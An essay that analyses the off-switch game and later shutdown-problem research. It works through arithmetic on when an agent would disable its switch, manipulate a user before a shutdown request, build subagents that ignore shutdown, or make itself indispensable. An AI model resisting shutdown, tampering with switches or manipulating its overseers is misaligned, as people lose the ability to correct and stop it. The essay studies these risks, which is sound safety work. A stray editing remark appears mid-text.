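# What single-decision off-switch models leave out: disabling switches, subagents and ongoing control

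## The off-switch game and its three choices

The off-switch game is a game theory model in which an artificial agent decides whether to leave a human in charge of its off switch. The agent is considering an action, and it can take the action, propose it and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) devised the model in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when an agent has a reason of its own to accept shutdown. It has become a common starting point for work on *corrigibility*, the property of accepting human correction and shutdown without undermining them.

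The problem predates the off-switch game. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power as one way people might keep thinking machines subservient. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to doubt that this would stay easy. An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so a capable agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

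In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to remove the agent's incentive to resist shutdown by redesigning its goal, so that it would shut down when someone pressed a button and otherwise do its work. They found no design that met all their requirements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead changed what the agent knows. Their agent works for the human but is unsure what the human wants.

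### The rules

The game has two players, a human and an agent (the paper's "robot"). Both receive the same payoff, which is the value of the outcome to the human. The value of the proposed action is a number, U. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it, because people cannot write down everything they care about in a form a machine could use.

The agent moves first and picks one of three moves.

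- **Act.** The agent goes ahead without the human's approval, and the outcome is worth U.
- **Wait.** The agent tells the human what it proposes. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or presses the switch, which is worth 0.
- **Off.** The agent shuts itself down, which is worth 0.

The human gets a turn only if the agent waits. This turn is called the *query*, and the game ends when the human answers.

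| Agent's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Off | 0 | 0 |

These moves are meant as broad categories. Act covers every way of keeping the human from switching the agent off, including disabling the switch.

Russell has illustrated the game with an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its owner, and all the arithmetic here uses a simplified version of that case. Suppose the agent thinks the booking is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, and the owner knows whether they want the booking, the owner will allow it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

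The *incentive to wait*, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two alternatives:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E stands for the agent's expectation and π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. In the hotel case, Δ = 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that maximises expected value waits when Δ is positive. When Δ is negative, it acts if it expects the action to do good and otherwise switches itself off.

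### Why waiting pays

The main theorem concerns a rational human, meaning one who allows the action when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. For such a human the formula reduces to

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The left-hand term is the gain from waiting rather than switching off. It comes from the good bookings that still go through and equals 10 × 0.6 = 6. The right-hand term is the gain from waiting rather than acting. It comes from the bad bookings that the owner stops and equals 10 × 0.4 = 4. Δ is the smaller of the two because the agent compares waiting with its best alternative. Neither term can fall below zero, so the agent never loses by waiting for a rational human. It strictly gains if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

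Greater confidence shrinks the gain from asking but doesn't eliminate it. An agent 99% sure that the owner wants the hotel expects 9.8 from booking at once and 9.9 from asking. Δ falls to 0.1, but the agent still does better by asking because asking carries no penalty in this game.

The agent in the game keeps its switch because a press from a sensible human is evidence of a mistake, so the result depends on the human's answer carrying information about U. If the owner were replaced by a coin that allowed the booking half the time, whatever it was worth, waiting would yield half of 2, which is less than acting yields. The authors compare such a switch to lightning, because an agent has no reason to welcome an interruption unrelated to whether its plan is good.

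Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under that theorem, someone who maximises expected utility and updates beliefs correctly can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the analogy is imperfect. A person who looks at evidence can still decide either way, whereas an agent that waits hands the decision to the human and cannot book the hotel if the human says no. This difference matters only if the human can make mistakes.

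### A human who makes mistakes

Let the owner give the wrong answer at rate *e*, refusing good bookings and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

and Δ = 4 − 10e. At an error rate of 10% waiting is worth 5 and still beats acting easily. At 40% it is worth 2, exactly as much as acting, and beyond that the agent books without asking. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the general formula for arbitrary beliefs and for error rates that may differ between good and bad actions. (Their theorem as printed has the wrong probability in the term for bad actions; the proof beneath it has the right one.)

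The 40% is also the probability that the agent's own best guess, "book", is wrong. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the agent waits exactly when it thinks the human is less likely to err than it is. So the 99% confident agent tolerates an error rate of only 1%. Unequal stakes can push the tolerance below the agent's own chance of error. In Neth's version of the hotel case, the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so the agent is 90% sure that booking is right. Yet it stops waiting once the human's error rate passes about 1.2%, because bad bookings lose 5 on average while good ones gain 45, so wrongly refusing a hotel loses far more than wrongly allowing one.

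An agent that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. It loses nothing by waiting only if the human never makes mistakes, and any chance of a wrong answer gives it a reason to decide for itself. "The Off-Switch Game" accepts this and argues that it is sometimes correct, giving the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch.

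In their own analysis the human's errors are not equally likely everywhere. They use a "noisily rational" human, who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A β near zero gives a rational human and a very large β gives one who answers at random. In the hotel case, with both outcomes 10 away from zero, the 40% threshold corresponds to a β of about 25. For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they then obtain

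Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π′ is the rate at which the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The agent's uncertainty and the human's discernment push Δ up. A strong opinion on the agent's side, combined with a human who often overrules it, pushes Δ down.

Designers could make the agent very unsure, but according to the paper, an agent less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the people it serves, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose among. Neth is more critical of the approach. It was attractive because the agent would defer even if nobody had specified human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the agent's initial confidence, designers have to get its starting beliefs right instead, and Neth sees no reason to expect that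 to be easier.

I find... 

[Delete the stray words "I find..." just above; they are a slip and not part of the section.]

Neth's objection and the error-rate results concern whether the agent will choose to wait. A separate question is how much we can infer about human control from an agent's waiting.

### What "corrigible" means inside the game and outside it

In the game, an agent is corrigible if it waits. Later writers have adopted this as a working definition. For example, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* takes its test of corrigibility directly from the game. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an agent serves a human whose preferences it has to learn.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit the term "corrigible" to the 2015 paper and say it applies to agents that let humans switch them off.

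The 2015 definition asks for a good deal more. Soares and colleagues list four things that a corrigible agent must do at a minimum:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the breakage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

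Tolerating shutdown is the criterion the game captures well. If the agent waits and the human says "no", the agent stops, and the theorem gives it a reason to accept that. The fit is still partial, because the human in the game can turn the agent off but cannot alter it.

None of the three moves lets the agent manipulate the human. The human's answer depends on U, and the agent cannot change what the human knows or how the human decides. For example, the hotel assistant cannot describe the room as cheaper than it is. The game similarly leaves out repair, because the switch works unless the agent bypasses it, so there is never a fault to fix or report.

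The agent has no opportunity to build new systems. In the table, the value of a press is 0, which is right if pressing the switch stops everything. If the assistant had already passed the booking to a second program that ignored the switch, the value would have to be U.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write that agents of this cooperative kind satisfy all four criteria in some toy problems, and cite the off-switch game. The agent in that game has no means of lying, breaking a switch or building a successor, so it cannot violate a rule against doing so. Its compliance is therefore poor evidence about an agent that has those means. Carey and Everitt's own model gives the agent a decision before the human's request as well as one after it. It also separates the agent's decision to obey from the *shutdown event*, in which the agent and all its subagents have stopped.

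In the 2015 paper's toy model, the agent acts, the programmers decide whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. The first move gives the agent a chance to deceive the programmers or build a disobedient successor before they decide. The off-switch game leaves out this early move, but it adds a human whose decision reflects what the human wants.

Narrowing the subject can be reasonable. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the same four criteria and sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of control to study shutdown alone. But this narrower problem still requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests. An agent can violate that requirement before the query, and the off-switch game includes no actions for the agent at that point.

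### The authors' defence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that their game left out a lot. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Like that game, theirs is an abstraction that represents many messier situations, with "many humans, many machines, complex interactions over time, communication, deception, physical coercion". They expect the central lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to hold when these details are added.

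"The Off-Switch Game" also lists complications for later work: a penalty for disabling the switch, more options for the agent, a human unsure of the agent's plans, a second human, a sequence of decisions, and an agent whose model of the human is wrong. In the game, the agent can learn about U only from the human's answer. The paper also notes that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it wanted to know, and then decide.

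That last complication can change the agent's choice in the hotel case. Suppose the agent could disable the switch and then learn the booking's exact value without penalty. It would book only when booking was good, for an expected value of 6, the same as waiting for an owner who never errs. If the owner errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, so the agent prefers to disable the switch. The agent is as uncertain about U as before, but it now has another option.

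The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore defends part of the result. An agent that is unsure what a human wants, and believes the human's answer is informative, has a reason to hear that answer. This holds well beyond the three-move game. But whether waiting is still the best move depends on which other moves are available, and that can't be determined from a model with only three moves.

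Researchers have since taken up several items on the list. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that agents that are corrigible individually can become incorrigible as a group when they respond to one another strategically. Another variant gives the human and the agent different partial views of the situation. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's communication as a signal from which the agent estimates preferences. It gives a new proof that the agent never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, and leaves repeated interaction for future work. It too interprets any refusal to defer as disabling the switch.

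Carey and Everitt defend one-step models on different grounds, arguing that a single interaction can serve as a snapshot of a longer process in which someone could shut the system down at each moment. This works in their model because the agent's earlier decision represents everything it did before the snapshot. The off-switch game has no such decision, so it leaves out what the agent did beforehand.

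The game's structure leaves out four things. It does not distinguish tampering, which is any step that makes the switch less likely to work or to be pressed, from acting without permission. It omits anything the agent does before the query to shape the human's answer. It has no subagents, so stopping the agent always stops the work. It also ends after one answer, whereas a deployed system keeps running and people may need to stop it later.

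## Acting without asking and disabling the switch are different moves

The off-switch game uses one move, "act", for both going ahead without asking and disabling the switch, and it gives both the same payoff, U. If the hotel assistant books a room without asking, its owner can still turn it off that evening, unless it has also disabled the switch by changing the password the owner needs to stop it.

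Treating acting without asking and disabling the switch as one move does no harm when there is only one decision, because the booking ends the game and a working switch has no further use. The main theorem also holds for either kind of acting, since waiting for a rational human is at least as good as both. The merger causes trouble when a calculation shows that the agent prefers to act, because the payoff table doesn't show whether the owner loses only that decision or every later one too.

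The difference appears once the agent keeps running. Suppose the assistant thinks each booking is good with probability 0.6, as before, but has misjudged its owner, who would like only 20% of these hotels. The owner loses 6 on average from each booking it makes without asking (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6). An owner with a working switch can turn the assistant off after one booking, which limits the expected loss to 6. If the assistant has disabled the switch and goes on to make ten bookings, the expected loss is 60.

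The agent's incentives for the two moves also differ. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an agent is a lasting obstacle if the agent treats its goal as settled. Weakening that power helps the agent for as long as it runs, whereas skipping a query helps it once. Clark adds that, under the conditions of the off-switch game, the incentive reverses for an agent that is unsure of its goal, because an override may correct a mistake. An unsure agent could therefore skip a trivial query and still have a reason to keep the switch working. Designers can also reward this directly, as Aran Nayebi does with a separate reward for keeping the switch working.

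### The File Deletion Game

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the agent different information. They find that the agent may then do better by not waiting, even if the human is perfectly rational, and they describe this as an incentive to disable the off switch.

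Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. Another program writes the deletion code, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant can see which kind it is. The assistant can run the code at once, ask the user, or drop the task, which is worth 0. The value of running the code depends on both facts:

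| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 stands for a crash. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits, the user has to answer without knowing the kind of code. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the user agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average.

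Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the user only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the code is modern, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is 7/4, and every other pair of strategies averages less.

The "incorrigible" move in this example is running an old script without permission, and the worst that can happen is that the files stay where they are. The assistant doesn't touch the off-switch, so the user could still refuse the next script or turn the assistant off a minute later. A diagram in the paper labels the move "disable the off-switch and act", but the formal definition requires only that the assistant act unilaterally, and the arithmetic assumes nothing more. If we added disabling the switch as a separate move with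 even a tiny penalty, it would be worth slightly less than just running the script, and the assistant would never choose it. The example is therefore good evidence that a helpful agent may act without asking, but no evidence that it would tamper with its off-switch.

Skipping the query here also closely resembles ordinary delegation. Both players receive the same payoff, so the user gains from the policy and might well have told the assistant in advance not to bother asking about legacy scripts. Garber and colleagues say that one reason to worry about an agent that maximises the human's payoff is that the payoff may leave out some of what the human wants. For a user who values being asked, for instance, the payoff table would need to be different.

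The assistant no longer has a reason to skip asking if it can tell the user what kind of code it has. The user then allows legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0 and refuses the other two combinations, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal strategy in which it always waits.

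Smaller improvements in information do not reliably make an agent wait more often. In some games, one extra message turns an agent that always waits into one that almost never does. In a variant of the file game with three system versions, letting the user see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant stops asking about one of the two kinds of code. Here too, it does not disable the switch.

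### Disabling the switch in order to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised the possibility that an agent could disable the switch, learn the truth and then decide. That option does give the agent a motive to tamper. With an owner who errs 10% of the time, it was worth 6 to the hotel assistant, while waiting was worth 5.

This comparison combines the benefit of learning with the benefit of disabling the switch. In the off-switch game, the owner can press the switch only when the agent asks. An agent that could learn the truth with its switch intact would therefore get the full 6 by booking good hotels without asking, and disabling the switch would add nothing. Real owners can press the switch at any time. Suppose, then, that the owner watches the agent and allows or blocks every booking it tries to make, whether or not it asks, and is still wrong 10% of the time.

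| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Waits, knowing no more than before | 5 |
| Learns the truth and leaves the switch alone | 5.4 |
| Disables the switch, learns the truth and decides | 6 |

An agent that knows the truth attempts only good bookings, so it no longer matters that the owner lets some bad ones through. The owner still blocks 10% of the good ones, so the expected value is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4. Learning adds 0.4, and disabling the switch adds another 0.6, the value of the good bookings that the owner would wrongly stop. With an owner who never errs, all three rows would be 6. In this example, a penalty for disabling the switch would deter the agent if it exceeded 0.6, or 1 if the agent could get the information only by disabling the switch first.

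Uncertainty makes information valuable to the agent, but the information doesn't have to come from the owner. If another source is wrong at rate *d*, disabling the switch and learning from that source is worth 6 − 10*d*, while waiting for the owner is worth 6 − 10*e*. The agent therefore relies on whichever source it believes is more accurate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation MIRI has made a broader version of this argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to Russell's research group at Berkeley. Once an agent that learns people's preferences by observing them has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may avoid shutdown now so that it can later act on what it will have learned.

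How much this matters depends on whether the finished picture is right. If it is, the owner receives 6 and loses nothing when the agent disables the switch. But suppose the agent believes its source is perfect when the source is wrong 30% of the time. The agent expects 6 and disables the switch, and the owner gets 6 − 3 = 3 instead of the 5 they would have got if the agent had waited. Designers could try to give the agent realistic doubts about its sources, but Neth's objection about starting beliefs applies here too.

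### Preventing, leaving or causing a press

Some later models include separate moves for tampering. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a shutdown instruction to each of the agent's options and distinguishes between blocking the instruction, causing a shutdown and deferring. Its first requirement is that blocking is never worthwhile when the instruction is to shut down.

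In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a result about when an agent will interfere. The agent has three moves and can influence only whether someone presses its shutdown button.

- **Leave** the button alone. The agent then expects a press with probability *g*.
- **Prevent** a press, or try to, which lowers the probability to *f*.
- **Cause** a press, or try to, which raises it to *h*.

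If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once, and otherwise it carries on. Its move changes the chances of these two results but has no effect on what follows either of them. Thornley then makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
2. It looks at least one step ahead and judges each move by what it expects to follow.
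3. It is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it left the button alone, tried to prevent a press or tried to cause one.
4. Shifting probability between things it is indifferent about makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first.

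Given these assumptions, an agent will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and to cause one if it prefers shutting down. This follows because the third and fourth assumptions ensure that the moves differ, for the agent, only in the chance of a press, and the sixth makes it choose the move with the best chance of bringing about what it prefers.

For example, suppose carrying on is worth 6 and shutting down 0, with *g* = 0.3, *f* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.9. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, preventing a press is worth 5.4, and causing a press is worth 0.6. In general, preventing a press adds (*g* − *f*) times the difference in value between carrying on and shutting down to the value of leaving the button alone. The theorem does not depend on such numbers, so it also covers agents that do not maximise expected value.

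The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between carrying on and shutting down, but a useful agent will rarely be that neutral. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two options or call them equal, it can be neutral about at most 6 of these pairs. In each of the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other, and interfering with the button could help it get the run it prefers.

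Making an agent sacrifice discoveries to prevent shutdown is only a limited deterrent. If the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and an agent needs some patience to be useful.

Thornley is exploring agents that cannot rank every pair of options and so have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad objects that this gives up too much, since a longer run is often better for everyone. Thorstad discusses a small grid game with two coins, where an agent can collect both by extending the run from two steps to five. An agent trained to have no preference between lengths chooses each one half the time, however many more coins the longer run offers.

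Thornley's theorem is compatible with the off-switch game, where an agent that expects to do good still leaves the switch alone, because the theorem is about buttons whose pressing gives the agent no information about its plan. In the game, with a perfectly rational owner, carrying on after the owner has declined to press is worth 10, because the owner stops every bad booking. Carrying on after the agent has blocked the button is worth only 2. The game's result depends on this difference, which Thornley's setting excludes by requiring the future after an unpressed button to be the same in both cases.

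### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad argues that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. Thorstad therefore adds a step to Thornley's setting, in which a human may request a shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button.

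A request can change what the agent believes. In the hotel case, the booking has an expected value of 2 before any request. If the owner errs 10% of the time, a request to stop raises the probability that the booking is bad from 40% to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, and lowers the expected value of carrying on to about −7. The agent then prefers to shut down, so by Thornley's theorem it will cause the button to be pressed rather than prevent it. Thornley would count that as a failure too, because humans would no longer control the button. Thorstad does not, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe arguably should encourage its own shutdown.

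This part of the reply works, but it has the same limits as the off-switch theorem. An agent that began 99% sure the booking was good is still about 92% sure after the request, so it values carrying on at about 8.3 and again prevents people from pressing the switch. Thorstad answers that people could express how strongly they object, and that even a small chance of catastrophe should then outweigh an ordinary benefit. That is plausible for an agent that takes such warnings as evidence and cares about the catastrophe.

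The added step also gives the agent no chance to act before the request. An agent that complies with requests may still prefer to prevent them. In the hotel case, listening to requests is worth 5 to the agent. Blocking them is worth 2 if the agent must then book blindly, but 6 if it can learn the truth elsewhere. As Thorstad states the shutdown problem, agents must not try to prevent requests, and this part of the reply doesn't ensure that.

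Thorstad's other point is about the third assumption, that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button. Once someone has asked it to stop, an agent that respects human preferences will care whether it obeys or blocks the button, so the assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies.

How well this protects the button depends on how averse the agent is to blocking it. If the agent assigns blocking a penalty of *k*, it leaves the button alone only if *k* is greater than the gain from blocking. For the 99% confident agent, with *g* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the gain is 0.8 × 8.3, or about 6.7. If the stakes are a hundred times larger, *k* has to be above about 670. Thornley raises the concern that an aversion strong enough throughout training might be too weak when the agent meets an unusually large opportunity.

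Thornley also doubts that the aversion would be broad enough. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking a person's access to the button, but it may learn to avoid only that. It might still talk people out of pressing the button, threaten them, build a decoy, or make copies of itself that ignore the real button. No simple formula classifies all of these as manipulation.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train in such a specific aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. The difficulty of making agents do everything we want doesn't show that they have such extreme dispositions. Thorstad writes that the dog is sometimes disobedient, but "he will not eat me."

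The comparison is less reassuring about control than about harm. Clark points out that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare, which rules out destroying people, could still weaken their power to intervene, since doing so need not harm anyone. Thorstad's argument depends on agents that respect what people ask for as well as wishing them well.

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thorstad asks whether the theorem gives us reason to expect agents to resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't, unless we add premises about what those agents believe and care about. Thornley asks what would make us confident that a powerful agent will leave its button alone. The theorem is relevant to that question because at least one of its conditions has to fail for the agent to do so. Thorstad's reply identifies a good candidate for the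 condition that fails, but developers would still have to check that the agent they have built cares about requests strongly and broadly enough.

### What counts as the switch

All these models assume a clear event in which someone presses the button. Alex Turner, who works on the theory of power-seeking in AI, questioned that assumption in an exchange with Koen Holtman, who had designed a safety layer to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. Turner suggested that Holtman was using "corrigibility" in a very narrow sense, for an agent in a known environment whose designers could identify the button press in the agent's world model and make the agent indifferent to it. Turner asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or 1 from the switch could distinguish a human pressing the button from a rock that has fallen on it.

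Holtman answered that the agent doesn't try to tell whether a human or a rock pressed the button; any press is supposed to stop it. He did not trust a machine-learning system to make that distinction in every future emergency, and preferred to accept that a stray rock might occasionally stop the agent and cause some inconvenience. He said engineers already build systems that recognise simple inputs such as stop buttons, and can make more opaque systems robust by testing them and then keeping them in conditions like those of the tests. Turner doubted that this would work for an artificial general intelligence, because people might not survive the testing and cannot keep the world from changing afterwards. Holtman replied that zero risk is impossible and that the aim should be to reduce risk, for instance by confining an agent that runs a paperclip factory to the factory.

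Accidental presses matter more in the off-switch game than in Holtman's design. Suppose a rock lands on the hotel assistant's button 10% of the time, regardless of the booking, and the owner never errs. Waiting is now worth 5.4 instead of 6, so the agent would gain 0.6 by fitting a cover that keeps rocks off. The cover makes a press less likely, so it counts as tampering under the broad definition, but it takes control away from the owner only if they can't easily lift it. Holtman's agent has no reason to fit the cover, because it is indifferent to being stopped whether or not a press reflects anyone's judgement. In the off-switch game, the agent's reason to keep the switch is that a press does reflect the owner's judgement.

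## What an agent can do before the human is asked

The off-switch game begins when the agent has an action to propose. An assistant that has already been running for a week by then could have affected what its owner knows and wants, and how much the owner depends on it. Carey and Everitt include this earlier period in their two-decision model.

The model is a chain of five variables:

- D₁ is the agent's first decision, which stands for everything it does before the request.
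- H is the human's request, where H = 0 means "shut down" and H = 1 means "carry on".
- D₂ is the agent's second decision, which comes after the request.
- S is the shutdown event, where S = 0 means that everything has stopped.
- U is the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as a neutral level.

The agent can influence the request through D₁ and respond to it through D₂. The human can follow any rule in deciding what to request. Because D₂ and S are separate, the model also covers an agent that decides to stop but has already built subagents that keep running, and a human who shuts the agent down whatever it decides.

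### The chatbot

Carey and Everitt give the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It can steer the conversation before the user decides whether to leave. If the user asks to stop, it can open a new chat window and keep talking.

In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) models a chatbot whose user is equally likely to like or dislike the conversation. Continuing is worth +1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. If the chatbot leaves users alone, only those who dislike the conversation ask to stop. If it manipulates them, only those who like the conversation ask to stop.

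| Before the request | After the request | User who likes talking | User who dislikes talking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | Obeys | +1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Leaves the user alone | Carries on regardless | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates | Obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulates | Does the opposite | +1 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the three-move game, a chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them would count as corrigible, because it waits for their decision and accepts it. But its users do worse on average than users of a chatbot that ignores requests.

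The reversal keeps the arithmetic simple, but it gives this chatbot no reason to manipulate anyone, because it drives away the users who would have stayed, and half of all users leave either way. More realistic manipulation would only make people stay. If every manipulated user stays, an obedient chatbot doubles the share of conversations that continue, from half to all, and the average value to users falls from 1/2 to 0.

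Some companion apps already manipulate users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play the user in chats with popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. The apps replied to 37% of these farewells with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies of this kind increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

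A person using such an app can close it at any moment, so in that sense the off switch works. But a user who stays out of guilt or curiosity reveals much less about what they want, and the off-switch theorem relies on that information.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. The simplest is *obedience*:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

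Under this condition, the agent and all its subagents would certainly stop if the request were "shut down". The "do" notation comes from causal modelling and means we set the request ourselves, whatever the human would otherwise have said. The chatbot that opens a new window fails this condition.

Setting the request by hand matters because an agent may have arranged never to receive one. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version of obedience, which requires only that the agent stop whenever the human actually asks. A chatbot whose users never ask it to stop meets this version automatically, whatever it would do if somebody asked.

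*Vigilance* concerns the human. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse than stopping:

if E[U | what the human knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what the human knows], then H = 0

Here U_{S=0} is the value the human would get if the agent stopped. The agent has to ensure that the human is vigilant with probability 1. An agent that manipulates a user into staying in a conversation they dislike fails this condition. Whether the condition is met depends on the person as well as the agent, so the same chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

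Vigilance also deals with withheld information, though less completely than Carey and Everitt suggest. They write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. But the formula measures people's vigilance against what they know, and the agent may have decided what they know.

Suppose the hotel assistant can tell which bookings its owner would want, but the owner can't. If 60% of bookings are good and the assistant says nothing, the average booking is worth 2 to the owner. That is better than stopping, so an owner who allows every booking counts as vigilant. If the assistant had shared its information, the owner would have stopped the bad 40% and averaged 6 per booking. By keeping quiet, the assistant avoids those refusals and still meets the condition.

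If only 40% of bookings are good, the average is −2, and an owner who allows them all is no longer vigilant. So the condition rules out silence that leaves the human worse off than stopping would, but permits silence that only makes a good outcome less good. The same applies to an assistant that describes every hotel as excellent, because the formula uses the true odds under the agent's policy, not the owner's beliefs.

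An owner who knows nothing can always be vigilant by asking the agent to stop every time. Carey and Everitt point out that better information about what the agent will do lets people be vigilant without asking so often.

An agent can satisfy both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot has persuaded a user to keep their calendar, contacts and medication reminders in it. The conversations now do more harm than good, so carrying on is worth −2 to the user, but suddenly losing everything stored there would be worth −5. The chatbot would obey a request to stop, but a vigilant user doesn't make one because −2 is better than −5.

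To close this loophole, Carey and Everitt add *caution*:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Stopping the agent must, on average, leave the human no worse off than the neutral level. The chatbot fails this requirement because stopping it is worth −5. An agent can become indispensable without scheming. For example, an agent that runs an electricity network is dangerous to switch off abruptly because of the job it does.

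Caution compares shutdown with the neutral level, so an agent can make a user dependent on it and still pass if it also provides enough benefit. If the chatbot had earlier given the same user help worth 8, carrying on would be worth 6 and stopping 3. The chatbot would then pass, even though the user still loses 3 by switching it off. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar gap for manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and still be shutdown instructable if the overall result were good enough.

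### Helpful agents that manipulate

The chatbot's manipulation is unsurprising because its goal conflicts with its users' interests. But an agent that shares the human's goal, like the one in the off-switch game, can also have a reason to manipulate if it can act before the human is asked.

In an example from Carey and Everitt's appendix, an operator prefers one of three options, and the agent can distort the operator's report before choosing among them. With one type of operator, the distortion shifts every report by one place, so the agent can undo it and recover the true preference. The other type reports accurately whatever the agent does. An agent confident that it faces the first type does best by distorting the report and then correcting for the distortion. If the operator is actually the second type, the correction turns an accurate report into a wrong one, and the operator gets −2/3.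 An agent that didn't try to distort the report and simply obeyed it would get 2/3 with either type.

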